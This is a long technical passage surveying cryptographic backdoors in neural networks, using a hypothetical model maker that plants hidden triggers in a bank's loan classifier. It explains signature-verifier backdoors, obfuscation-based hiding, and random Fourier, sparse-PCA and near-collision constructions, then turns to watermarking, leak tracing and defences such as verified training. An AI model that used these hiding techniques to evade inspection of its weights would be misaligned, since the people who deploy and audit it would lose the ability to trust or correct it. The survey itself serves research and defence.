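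According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed in 2006 that a network of depth 2 can decrypt messages in a lattice-based encryption scheme if the secret key is built into its weights. Yet no efficient method can learn this small network from examples, as long as the scheme is secure. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt bits of their own choice and so produce as many labelled examples as they want. If those examples were enough to learn decryption efficiently, anyone could read other people's messages.

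The same argument doesn't work for signatures, because unforgeability doesn't stop outsiders from learning to recognise a valid one. In the lattice scheme, each valid signature gives linear equations in which the entries of B and y are the unknowns. With enough signatures, about 20 million at the sizes used earlier, outsiders could use linear algebra to recover an equivalent verifier. This wouldn't help them forge signatures, since the verifier only replaces the public verification key.

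Gradient training adjusts the weights in small steps rather than solving equations in this way. Nearly correct signatures still fail, so a partly correct verifier may get hardly any more examples right than no verifier at all. Ordinary training data gives even less guidance because it contains no valid signatures, so a network without a verifier fits it equally well.

These difficulties make it very unlikely that an honest training run would produce a signature verifier by accident, but they don't hinder Snoogle, which can edit the weights directly.

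## Hiding the backdoor from someone who can read the weights

A bank that opens the file of a network with a plain signature backdoor can find both the verifier and the verification key. The verifier is a logic circuit whose weights are mostly exactly 1 or −1, whereas training produces irregular weights such as 0.0173 or −0.4821. An Ed25519 verifier contains hundreds of millions of weights equal to 1, and an honestly trained classifier contains almost none. The bank can quickly distinguish the two kinds of model by counting these weights, so the backdoor isn't white-box undetectable.

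Snoogle could try to disguise the circuit by shuffling the units within each layer, or by multiplying everything that goes into a ReLU by 3.7 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3.7. Neither change affects the network's answers. Nobody has proved that such tricks stop a determined reader, and some traces are hard to remove. For example, the verifier's last unit outputs 0 on every ordinary application despite its strong connection to the final decision. Honest networks also contain units that never activate, so this isn't proof of a backdoor, but the bank could start its search with such units.

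Once the bank has found the verifier, it can easily disable it by raising the threshold of the verifier's last unit beyond the reach of any input. The selector then always passes on the clean label, which restores the clean model exactly, without retraining. The bank still can't trigger the original backdoor, because the signing key isn't in the file.

Snoogle therefore wants to hide the verifier to keep the bank from noticing it or removing it. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that obfuscation might make the backdoor harder to remove, but that the standard form was too weak to make it undetectable.

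### Why obfuscation alone is not enough

An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand, while keeping its behavior the same and its speed reasonable. Ideally, nobody could learn more by reading the rewritten program than by querying it. With such an obfuscator, the proof for black-box access would also cover people who read the weights. But Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

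They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An iO scheme must rewrite a circuit without changing its output on any input. It must also ensure that if two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. For example, "x AND (y OR z)" always gives the same result as "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)". The first has two gates and the second has three, so the guarantee would apply only after someone added an idle gate to the first.

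The clean and backdoored classifiers disagree on some inputs because valid signatures exist. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image with an Ed25519 signature, the signed part w has 5,759 bits. Nearly every possible w has a signature that reverses the clean label, so the two classifiers disagree on roughly 2⁵⁷⁵⁹ inputs. No outsider can efficiently find even one of these, but iO's guarantee applies only when no such inputs exist.

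An artificial obfuscator illustrates the gap. It replaces every circuit with the smallest circuit that computes the same function, breaking ties alphabetically. Equivalent circuits then become identical, so this obfuscator satisfies the definition perfectly, although it would take far too long to run. If Snoogle applied it to the backdoored classifier, the result would still have to verify signatures, and the definition doesn't rule out a reader recognising the verifier.

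Differing-inputs obfuscation, a stronger notion, would hide the signature backdoor directly. It makes the obfuscated versions of two circuits indistinguishable whenever no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the originals differ. No efficient algorithm can find such an input for the clean and backdoored classifiers, even when given both to read.

Cryptographers are much less confident that differing-inputs obfuscation exists than that ordinary iO does. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Daniel Wichs showed in 2014 that its most general form conflicts with another plausible assumption about obfuscation. Ordinary iO is known to be enough when two circuits differ on only polynomially many inputs, but the signature backdoor changes the output on exponentially many.

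### A password that may not exist

Kalavasis and colleagues found a way to use ordinary iO. They add a password check to the signature check, and the backdoor opens only if both succeed. The low-order bits of the input hold a password p of λ bits and a signature σ. The model contains a verification key and a stored string r, which is twice as long as the password. With G standing for a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input, the backdoor opens when

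$$G(p) = r \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Verify}(vk, x_C, \sigma) = \text{accept},$$

where x_C is the high-order part of the input. The model then returns an output that the maker chose in advance, such as approval. To make a working backdoor, Snoogle picks a random password p\* and stores r = G(p\*).

The password check is meant to make it impossible to tell whether a working password exists. Kalavasis and colleagues first consider storing a logical formula instead, with a solution as the password. Snoogle's formula would have a solution, and an honest provider's formula would have none. Deciding whether formulas have solutions is believed to be hard, but only in the sense that no efficient algorithm gets every formula right. Snoogle's formula could still be easy, or an observer could happen to know its solution. A pseudorandom generator avoids these problems because its outputs are hard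 to recognise when the maker picks the password at random.

The proof moves from the backdoored model to the clean one through an intermediate model, in which r is a truly random string.

1. Suppose an efficient observer could tell the obfuscated backdoored model from the obfuscated intermediate one. Anyone could then use this observer to break the generator, by building a model around a string of unknown origin, obfuscating it and showing it to the observer. If the generator is secure, the observer's advantage is therefore negligible.
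2. A random r almost certainly has no password, because at most one in 2^λ strings of that length is an output of the generator.
3. If r has no password, the password check fails on every input. The intermediate model then always gives the clean model's answer, even on inputs with valid signatures.
4. The intermediate and clean models now agree everywhere, so iO applies. No efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

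An observer's advantage in telling the backdoored model from the clean one is at most the sum of three negligible amounts, so it is negligible too.

The intermediate model still contains the signature verifier, but it is dead code. A signature check alone could not make the verifier dead code, because a genuine verification key always has valid signatures. The password check works because nobody can tell a string that has a password from one that doesn't.

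The published proof compares G(p) with G(r), but r is too long to be an input to G. The proof works if the check compares G(p) with r itself, as above. For iO to apply, the clean circuit must also be as large as the backdoored one, so honest providers would have to pad their models with enough idle gates to match the size of the signature verifier. The published procedure omits this padding, so the bank might recognise a backdoored model by its size.

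The signature check plays no part in hiding the backdoor and is only needed to make it non-replicable.

The shared password makes triggered applications easier to detect, because they all contain the same p\* in the same place. If the low-order bits of ordinary applications vary freely, two unrelated applications will almost never share a 128-bit string by chance. A bank could therefore find Snoogle's customers by searching its log for repeats, without understanding the network.

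### From a network to a circuit and back

iO is defined for circuits, so the maker converts the trained network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The circuit rounds each input to k binary places. If the network's output changes by at most L times as much as its input, this rounding changes the output by at most L/2^k.

Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network runs into the problem Shamir pointed out, since a continuous network can't extract exact bits from every input. For an input of n numbers, Kalavasis and colleagues make 2n + 1 copies, shift each by a different tiny amount, run the circuit on each copy and take the median answer. Shamir's repair instead blanks the output near the boundaries between bits. More than half of the shifted copies avoid every boundary and give answers that are correct up to a small error,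 so the median is too. For a 28 by 28 image, the network would have to contain 1,569 copies of an already enormous obfuscated circuit.

These conversions don't help an observer detect the backdoor. They are public procedures that work the same way on clean and backdoored circuits, so an observer who could tell the final networks apart could also tell the obfuscated circuits apart.

### The price of obfuscation

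The theorem compares an obfuscated backdoored model with an obfuscated clean one. If honest providers deliver ordinary networks, the bank can reject Snoogle's model because it is obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Weights can reveal a firm's methods and parts of its training data, and software companies already protect themselves in a similar way, as Microsoft does by distributing Office as machine code without the source.

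Nobody can hide a backdoor with iO today. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build iO from well-studied assumptions, which made it much more credible that iO exists but did not make it usable. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting backdoors as far from practical, and object that even the honest models are contrived because they contain obfuscated circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether heuristic obfuscation could give a practical version and whether something weaker than iO would be enough. In principle, their method also extends to language models.

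The result mainly gives the bank a reason to insist on a readable model. It doesn't show that Snoogle could hide a signature verifier in the kind of network that ordinary training produces.

### Flipping random Fourier features

Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that some backdoors that contain no verifier can hide in ordinary-looking weights. These backdoors exploit training methods that choose part of the network at random and never change it, so the maker can hide a secret in the supposedly random numbers.

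One such method is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a list g of d weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and a random phase b between 0 and 1. On an input x, the unit returns the feature

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big),$$

where ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the results. Training only chooses how much weight the output gives to each feature. The label is the sign of the weighted sum.

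To plant the backdoor, the maker chooses a secret list of numbers bk and draws each unit's weights so that ⟨g, bk⟩ is very close to a whole number plus ½. Adding bk to an input then moves every cosine by half a period, since whole periods make no difference:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x + bk\rangle + b)\big) \approx \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b) + \pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big).$$

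Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum changes sign too, and the label flips. It doesn't matter how training chose the output weights.

In the following toy network, the key is (2, 1), the input is (1, 1), and the triggered input is therefore (3, 2).

| Weights g | ⟨g, bk⟩ | Phase b | Feature before | Feature after | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9) | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.309 | 0.309 | 1 |
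| (−0.4, 0.3) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.809 | −0.809 | 2 |
| (0.7, −0.9) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.809 | −0.809 | −1 |

The weighted sum goes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the label changes from approval to denial. Adding the key a second time would shift every cosine by a full period and restore the original label.

In a real network, the maker adds a little noise, so ⟨g, bk⟩ is only close to a half. If it differs from a half by 0.01, the feature is off by at most 0.063. These errors can prevent the flip only if the original score was close to zero.

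#### Why the weights look random

Suppose the key has length 20. For honestly drawn weights, ⟨g, bk⟩ has a standard deviation of 20, so its values spread over dozens of whole numbers and every fractional part is about equally likely. The maker only needs to move each value to the nearest half-integer, a change of at most ½. Someone who knew the key would see that the weights lie in thin parallel slabs perpendicular to it, but along almost any other direction they look normally distributed.

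The proof relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors. An observer receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d normally distributed numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either every z is random, or a secret direction s determines it through

$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where γ is a fixed scale and e is small noise. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that telling the two cases apart is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. Their result requires γ to be at least about √d and the noise to be no smaller than one over a polynomial.

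An observer who could recognise a backdoored network could also recognise weights with a hidden direction, because anyone can train an output layer on a set of weights and show the observer the result. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable if the lattice problems are hard, even if the observer also sees the training data and the random numbers that the maker claims to have used.

Statistical tools that catch many poisoned models don't help here, because they detect directions in which the data is unusually spread out, and moving each value by at most ½ hardly changes a standard deviation of 20.

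Snoogle could even follow the agreed training procedure exactly, on data the bank supplied, and prove that it had done so. To plant the backdoor, it only has to tamper with the random number generator. Collins and colleagues have since implemented this construction.

#### One triggered input gives the key away

Since the trigger is the same for every input, a customer who has both the original and the triggered version of an application can subtract one from the other to get bk. The customer can then flip the label of any other application.

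Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn: an outsider who has never seen a triggered input can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Suppose the network has 1,000 inputs, which can take any real values, and 500 hidden units. An outsider who has the weights looks for a change δ with ⟨g, δ⟩ = ½ for every unit. This gives 500 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a computer can solve at once. The shortest solution typically has a length of about 0.5, and adding it to the input flips every feature exactly. The key changes far fewer coordinates, but its length is on the order of d^ε, or about 5.6 for d = 1,000 and ε = ¼, so it moves the input more than ten times as far.

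The same equations flip the clean model's label, because the outsider doesn't use the planted slabs. Snoogle has hidden its key but gained little by doing so. A network that anyone can fool this way was never robust, so the example also doesn't show how a backdoor could deceive a robustness certifier. The signature construction is better evidence for that.

#### The sparse-PCA version

Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of randomly weighted ReLUs. The maker chooses a secret direction that involves only a few input coordinates and draws the weights so that they vary slightly more along it than along other directions. Moving an input in that direction increases the spread of the values entering the ReLUs.

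Because a ReLU discards negative values, its average output rises when its inputs are more widely spread. For normally distributed inputs centred on zero, the average output is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. The key holder can therefore widen the spread to raise the sum of many ReLUs, which raises the network's output.

Finding the secret direction is a sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem. Detecting the direction is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to detect whether a large random network of acquaintances contains a hidden group who all know one another. This backdoor is also replicable, because the key holder adds the same key to every input.

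Both constructions have only one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two recent papers that target practical image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use sparse PCA to hide backdoors in trained classifiers, and Eggen and colleagues (2026) plant theirs in a classifier's internal representation of the input.

### A planted near-collision in a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in networks of any depth. It lets the key holder change an input without noticeably changing the output, rather than flip a label with a small change. Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called a near-collision. This wouldn't get a refused loan approved, but it could matter in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match.

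The network must meet three constraints:

- Its first layer is a table A of independent, normally distributed weights, which turns n input numbers into a smaller number m. Training never changes this layer.
- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. This rules out the ordinary ReLU but allows a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

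The last constraint is essential. The first layer compresses its input, so anyone who could submit arbitrary real numbers could use linear algebra to find a change that leaves the layer's output the same. Finding a suitable change made of small whole numbers is the hard problem that protects the backdoor.

#### Planting the key

The key z is a random list of n entries, each +1 or −1. For each row of A, the maker draws weights from a normal distribution and adjusts them slightly so that the row's dot product with z is almost zero. Suppose z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the row is (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.6). Their dot product is −0.4, so the maker adds 0.1 times z to get (0.6, 1.1, −0.2, 0.7), whose dot product with z is 0. With 784 inputs, the typical adjustment is only about 0.04 per weight.

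After this, Az is tiny, so A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost the same as Ax for every input x. The later layers can't amplify this difference by much, so the network's final outputs on x and x + z are nearly the same.

A table without a backdoor already has near-collisions of this kind. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s. If the maker allows each row's product to be as large as κ√n, a given list passes the test for one row with probability about 0.8κ, and for all m rows with probability (0.8κ)^m. When κ is a little above 2^(−n/m), we can expect at least one list to pass. The planted key then looks like one of these natural solutions. An observer with unlimited time could find it by trying every list, but couldn't tell from this that somebody had planted it.

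The planted table is still not distributed exactly like an honest one. A table with 20 solutions could have come from 20 different keys, so the maker is more likely to produce it than a table with 10. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of solutions is rarely far from its average, so even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot tell the two kinds of model apart with an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

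#### How good the disguise is

Unlike the others, this guarantee holds against unlimited computing power and needs no unproved assumption. But √(m/n) is not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that nearly achieves this bound. The observer sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. Adjusting each row removes almost all of its component along z, which lowers the expected sum by about 1.

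For the experimental network, with 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs, the expected total is 200,704 for an honest model and about 200,448 for a backdoored one. The standard deviation is about 634, so an observer who guesses from one model's total would be right about 58% of the time. With 100 models from the same provider, the combined difference would be about four standard deviations, enough to expose a provider that had planted a key in all of them. If the observer's advantage on each model were negligible, combining 100 models would still leave it negligible.

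#### How much the key is worth

To measure what the key adds, Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{closest outputs an efficient outsider can produce}}{\text{furthest apart the key holder's outputs can be}}.$$

The key is useful only if this is above 1. They prove that, if standard lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least on the order of

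$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot D},$$

where D is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance.

The guarantee strengthens very quickly as the first layer compresses its input more. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With a first layer of 1,000 outputs, the formula gives a strength of around 10²¹, ignoring constant factors, even with a distortion of 10²⁰, which ten layers of leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.01 could produce. For the experimental network, however, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so the formula gives a value far below 1 and the theorem provides no guarantee.

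#### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues trained this network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. They trained it to produce embeddings rather than class labels because a final layer with only ten outputs would compress distances and break the second constraint. A simple classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

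They then added an enlarged copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than another picture of an ankle boot. To make room for the key, they first had to reduce the contrast of the pictures, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. They did not work out how detectable the backdoor was at this size.

A separate experiment tested whether outsiders could match the key on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. With 30 outputs, the planted key gave a result of length 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while three other algorithms got no lower than 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹. A standard test for normality found nothing suspicious in any row of a planted table.

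These keys lie outside the range that the proof covers. For the sizes tested, the closest near-collisions in an honest table would have a κ between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, while the planted ones had a κ of around 10⁻⁹. An honest table would almost certainly have no solution that good, so an observer with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient observers may still be unable to, but they leave this open.

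#### Proving who made a model

An honest maker can use the same key to prove that it made a model. It publishes z, and anyone can then check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. The check takes two queries and doesn't require the weights. An outsider who reads the whole model still can't efficiently find another list that passes.

Once the maker has published z, anybody can claim it as their own. The maker can avoid this by using a zero-knowledge proof to show others that it knows a suitable z without revealing z. Bogdanov and colleagues expect such a proof to be practical because the check is so simple.

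The guarantee applies only to the exact model the maker released. Someone who copied the model could adjust each row again to plant their own key. This would destroy the original near-collision and, with 784 inputs, typically change the first layer's output by about 4%. Each side could then prove that it made its own version, but a judge would need other evidence to decide which came first.

### How the constructions compare

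Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. None of these constructions provides such a backdoor. The only one with both properties requires honest providers to obfuscate their models, and the others that hide the backdoor from someone who can read the weights use the same trigger for every input.

| Backdoor | Training procedure | Access under which it stays hidden | Assumption | Replicable? |
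|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Black-box | One-way functions exist | No |
| Password and signature checks with iO | Any, followed by obfuscation | White-box | One-way functions and iO exist | No |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | White-box | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
| Sparse PCA | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | White-box | The planted clique problem is hard | Yes |
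| Planted near-collision | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | White-box, even with unlimited computing power, except for an advantage of about √(m/n) | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems to stop outsiders matching the key | Yes |

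## Signature checks used for ownership, access control and leak tracing

A mechanism that only its maker can trigger also has legitimate uses. Suppose Snoogle is honest, and a rival sells loan decisions that seem to come from a stolen copy of Snoogle's classifier. If Snoogle has given its model a watermark, a hidden response that it can demonstrate later, it can query the rival's service in front of an auditor and show that the service gives the same response.

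In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Anh Tu Ngo, Anupam Chattopadhyay and Subhamoy Maitra use signature checks to watermark a model, restrict it to authorised users and find out which customer leaked a copy. Their watermark is meant to avoid the weaknesses of an older kind that owners train into the network's weights.

### Watermarks trained into the weights

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues used the poisoning backdoor as a watermark. They assigned a random label to each of 100 abstract images and trained the network on them along with its ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, the marked network returned all 100 chosen labels, while an unmarked one returned 7 of them. Accuracy on ordinary images was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without it.

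An accuser could cheat by querying somebody else's model on random images and presenting the answers as a watermark. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish commitments to the images and labels in advance, for example on a timestamped public board. A commitment hides its contents until the owner opens it, and the owner can't change them. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments, and the judge checks that the labels are wrong for the images and that the suspect model returns nearly all of those labels.

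When the owner trained the mark in from the start, it survived four kinds of fine-tuning almost intact, but it weakened more when the network was adapted to a new task. A CIFAR-10 network adapted to another image collection still returned 72% of the chosen labels. An ImageNet network adapted to CIFAR-10 returned only 24%, which is still far above chance because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

A thief can remove backdoor-based watermarks more effectively than with ordinary fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed them completely from models trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without the trigger images or the original training data. The resulting models gave the trigger images their chosen labels no more often than random guessing would, and stayed close to the original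 accuracy.

Verifying a trained-in mark can also make it unusable for later checks, because anyone who has seen the revealed trigger images can retrain the network to stop recognizing them. Adi and colleagues suggest training in several sets of trigger images and revealing one set at a time, but too many sets lower the network's accuracy.

### A watermark confirmed with signed images

Ngo and colleagues place a signature verifier beside the network and leave the weights alone. The keys and test material are divided as follows:

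- The owner alone holds the signing key.
- The model contains the verification key.
- The auditor holds trigger images, a deliberately wrong label for each, and the owner's signature on each.

The auditor submits images with their signatures. If a signature is valid, the verifier replaces the classifier's answer with the prearranged wrong label. The auditor confirms the mark if the model returns these labels.

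Ngo and colleagues claim that nobody with only black-box access can detect the mark, and that nobody without the signing key can make a new signed trigger. Both claims carry over from the backdoor construction. Ngo and colleagues also prove that the mark survives any change to the classifier's weights, because the verifier doesn't use them. This is true almost by definition, since the proof assumes the verifier stays unchanged.

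A signature check could also let the owner make new triggers after releasing the model. An auditor could pick an image at random and ask the owner to sign it on the spot, which is impossible with a trained-in mark. For this to work, the signature should cover both the image and the wrong label. In the experiments, the owner computes each label with HMAC and the signing key. A deployed verifier would need that key to recompute the label, which would expose it.

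### A model that works only for authorised users

Ngo and colleagues reverse the backdoor for access control, so that a user with a valid signature gets the classifier's real answer and anyone else gets an altered one. Each authorised user holds a signing key and sends it to the system with a batch of images. The system turns a small corner of the first image into a message, signs it with the user's key and verifies the signature. If verification fails, the system swaps the top class's score with the score of a class chosen by a hash.

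Unforgeability keeps out anyone without a key, but this design loses much of the benefit of signatures because whoever runs or intercepts the service sees the user's signing key and can reuse it like a password. Users could avoid this by signing on their own machines and sending only the signature, but the signature would then have to cover the whole batch. Otherwise, an eavesdropper could copy the signed corner into the first image of another batch and reuse the signature, as with the fixed-message gate described earlier.

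The garbage answers may also be of some use to an outsider, because the swap changes only two scores. A service that returned all 1,000 ImageNet scores would still provide 998 correct ones.

### Tracing a leaked copy

To trace leaks, the owner gives each customer a separate copy of the model with its own pair of keys. All copies share one set of trigger images, but each has its own list of wrong labels, which the owner computes from the images and that customer's key. When the owner finds a leaked copy, they try each customer's key and look for a matching list.

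Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 customers, and every customer's copy matched its own list of labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, copies matched other customers' lists 10.04% of the time on average and 23% at most. Chance alone explains the 23%, because about one of the 9,900 possible pairings of a copy with another customer's list should match on at least 23 of 100 labels by luck.

It is less clear who should hold the tracing key. Ngo and colleagues' threat model has the owner sign a message for each customer with a single key, but their protocol gives each customer a signing key. Either way, the owner has to know every customer's labels, and could leak a customer's copy and blame that customer. An honest owner can use a match to identify whose copy leaked, but a court would need further evidence.

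Two customers could also compare their files. They would find the same classifier in both and differences only in the verifier, so they would know what to remove. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) also identifies leaked copies, but it does so by giving each user's copy a string of bits that appears in the model's responses to triggers learned during training.

### Accuracy and overhead

All three experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, and Dilithium2, which NIST later standardised in revised form as the smallest version of ML-DSA. The trigger images for watermarking and tracing were 100 MNIST digits.

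| Protocol | Measure | Dataset | With the right key or signatures | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Prearranged labels returned | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 14% |
| Watermark | Prearranged labels returned | ImageNet | 100% | 0% |
| Access control | Accuracy on ordinary images | CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| Access control | Accuracy on ordinary images | ImageNet | 80.11% | 0.09% |
| Leak tracing | Labels matched, own list against others' | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 10.04% |
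| Leak tracing | Labels matched, own list against others' | ImageNet | 100% | 0.10% |

The watermark left accuracy on ordinary images at 92.26% and 80.11%, the same as the clean models. The perfect verification scores mostly confirm that the code works, because the verifier is an ordinary program that accepts valid signatures and rejects others. Ngo and colleagues did not test the watermark against a thief who tampers with the verifier.

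Running time was measured only for the attack, which hides the signature in the image and reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80.11% to 1.03%. Extracting the message and a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The ratio was lower for larger networks, which take longer to run.

Ngo and colleagues give no timings for the three protective uses and no memory figures at all. Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since 100 Dilithium2 signatures take 242 kilobytes. Sending signatures separately from the images would avoid the slow extraction step.

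### What the watermark proves in a dispute

Ngo and colleagues assume that the thief obtains the model through malware or an insider. Such a thief probably has the whole package, including the verifier, and can delete the verifier without affecting the classifier, whereas removing a trained-in mark takes some retraining. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols strictly require black-box access and that a copy trained on the model's outputs loses the mark. They suggest query limits or access control to make such copying harder.

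A thief might defeat the ownership test without deleting anything from the model. A Dilithium2 signature doesn't fit in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image, so the auditor would have to send it separately, and the thief's service could refuse any input except images. A failed test therefore gives the auditor very little evidence about whether the model is stolen.

A successful test shows that somebody put the owner's verification key into this copy. But a thief can add a second verifier with a different key, or replace the first verifier, and then pass the same test. The signature scheme doesn't prevent this, because anyone can generate a key pair.

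When marks are trained into a network, fine-tuning may show which was added first. Adi and colleagues trained a second set of 100 images into a marked network and then fine-tuned it. The original mark remained, while the later one weakened considerably. Fine-tuning cannot show which of two verifiers was added first, because a verifier is a block of code beside the network.

#### Timestamps

The owner can show that their claim came first by publishing a timestamped commitment to the model and its verification key before releasing the model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this step in its general account of ownership disputes. If two people have valid claims, the judge accepts the earlier one. A thief who first saw the model after its release can't have committed to it before then. The near-collision that Bogdanov and colleagues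 propose as a proof of origin needs the same kind of outside evidence.

*MeMark* (2026), a watermark for spiking neural networks, accepts a key that matches at least 51 of 64 bits. All 20 embedded keys passed, and none of 30,000 random keys did. But if an unrelated key matches each bit with probability 1/2, about one in 1.06 million will pass by chance. Someone with the weights could search for such a key on their own computer and claim a watermark that nobody embedded, so *MeMark* requires owners to commit to the key and the model before publication.

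*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) derives the watermark by hashing the owner's key. This stops a forger from reading a suitable mark out of the weights and working backwards to a key. The forger could still try many keys if the matching rule were loose enough.

#### False claims against innocent developers

Timestamps don't protect an innocent developer from a false accusation of theft. Liu and colleagues consider an accuser who prepares adversarial examples likely to fool any model trained for the same task, and commits to them before a competitor releases its model. The competitor's model then returns the accuser's "secret" wrong labels. The attack worked against every scheme they tested, including the one by Adi and colleagues, and against Amazon's Rekognition image service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same problem for fingerprints, which identify a model by its existing behaviour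 without adding a mark.

A signature watermark can expose this trick. The auditor can submit each trigger image twice, once with a valid signature and once with a spoiled one. A model without the verifier gives the same answer both times, however misleading the image is. Only a model that contains the right verifier should change its answer. A successful test, combined with an early commitment, would be good evidence that the rival's copy came from Snoogle's release.

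Snoogle would still need other evidence against a thief who had removed the verifier. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) tests whether a suspect image generator shows signs of having memorised the owner's private training examples, and compares it with public models. The owner adds nothing to the model, so the thief has no separate block to delete. The method kept working after fine-tuning and small changes to the weights, but it only applies if the model has memorised some of the owner's private training data.

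### Letting the public check a watermark

*DHMark* (2026), which concerns marks in AI-written text, distinguishes public detection, which lets anyone run the test, from public verifiability, which also requires that the authorised party keeps control over making valid evidence. Digital signatures suit public verifiability well because an audit reveals signatures on particular images but not the signing key. A thief who sees those images can block them, but the owner can sign others.

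Checking a trained-in mark is more complicated because the trigger images are themselves the secret. Adi and colleagues outline a solution using zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner prove that the test succeeds without showing the images. One difficulty is that a human has to see the images to check that their labels are wrong.

Their solution has the owner commit to more images than necessary and the verifier choose about half at random to be opened. Each correctly labelled image the owner slipped in has an even chance of being opened, so an owner who slipped in 20 would escape detection with a probability of about one in a million. The unopened images stay secret for later proofs.

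Adi and colleagues left open the problem of making the proof efficient. In *ZKROWNN*, Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first automated system for proving ownership in this way. A third party can check its proof in less than a second, after receiving as little as a few kilobytes of data.

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies the same idea to watermarks in text generated by language models. In court, an owner who reveals the detection key risks losing the watermark, but an owner who keeps it secret can't show that the test was honest. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that the test was run correctly without revealing the key. It doesn't show when the owner chose the key, so the timestamp is still necessary. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), which adapts Adi and colleagues' trigger sets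 to a different kind of classifier, still has owners register a commitment before they deploy the model.

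## Neutralising a backdoor that cannot be found

The bank can cut out a signature verifier if it finds one in the network, but it can also take precautions without knowing whether there is a backdoor. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) lists such precautions as "blind backdoor removal", one of three families of defence. Another family, which needs only the model and a few correctly labelled samples, includes a method that searches for the smallest change that pushes an input into each class. That search would have to forge a signature to find a signature backdoor.

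### Proving that training was honest

The earliest precaution is to make Snoogle prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Cryptographers have designed such proofs for long computations, and checking one takes far less work than repeating the computation. If Snoogle ran a different program, or added a verifier to the finished network, the check would fail with high probability.

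The proof also has to cover the random numbers that training uses. A proof that covered just the program and the data would certify a model with the random Fourier features backdoor as honest, because Snoogle can plant that backdoor by tampering only with the random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close the gap:

- The bank draws the random numbers and supplies them along with the data.
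- Snoogle proves that it drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, draw the numbers together.

In the third case, each server can pick a random string of bits and publish a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers open them and combine the strings with a bitwise XOR. The result is random if at least one of the strings is. Without the commitments, the last server to publish could read the other strings and choose its own to produce any result it wanted. A server can still refuse to open its commitment, so the servers need a rule for handling refusals.

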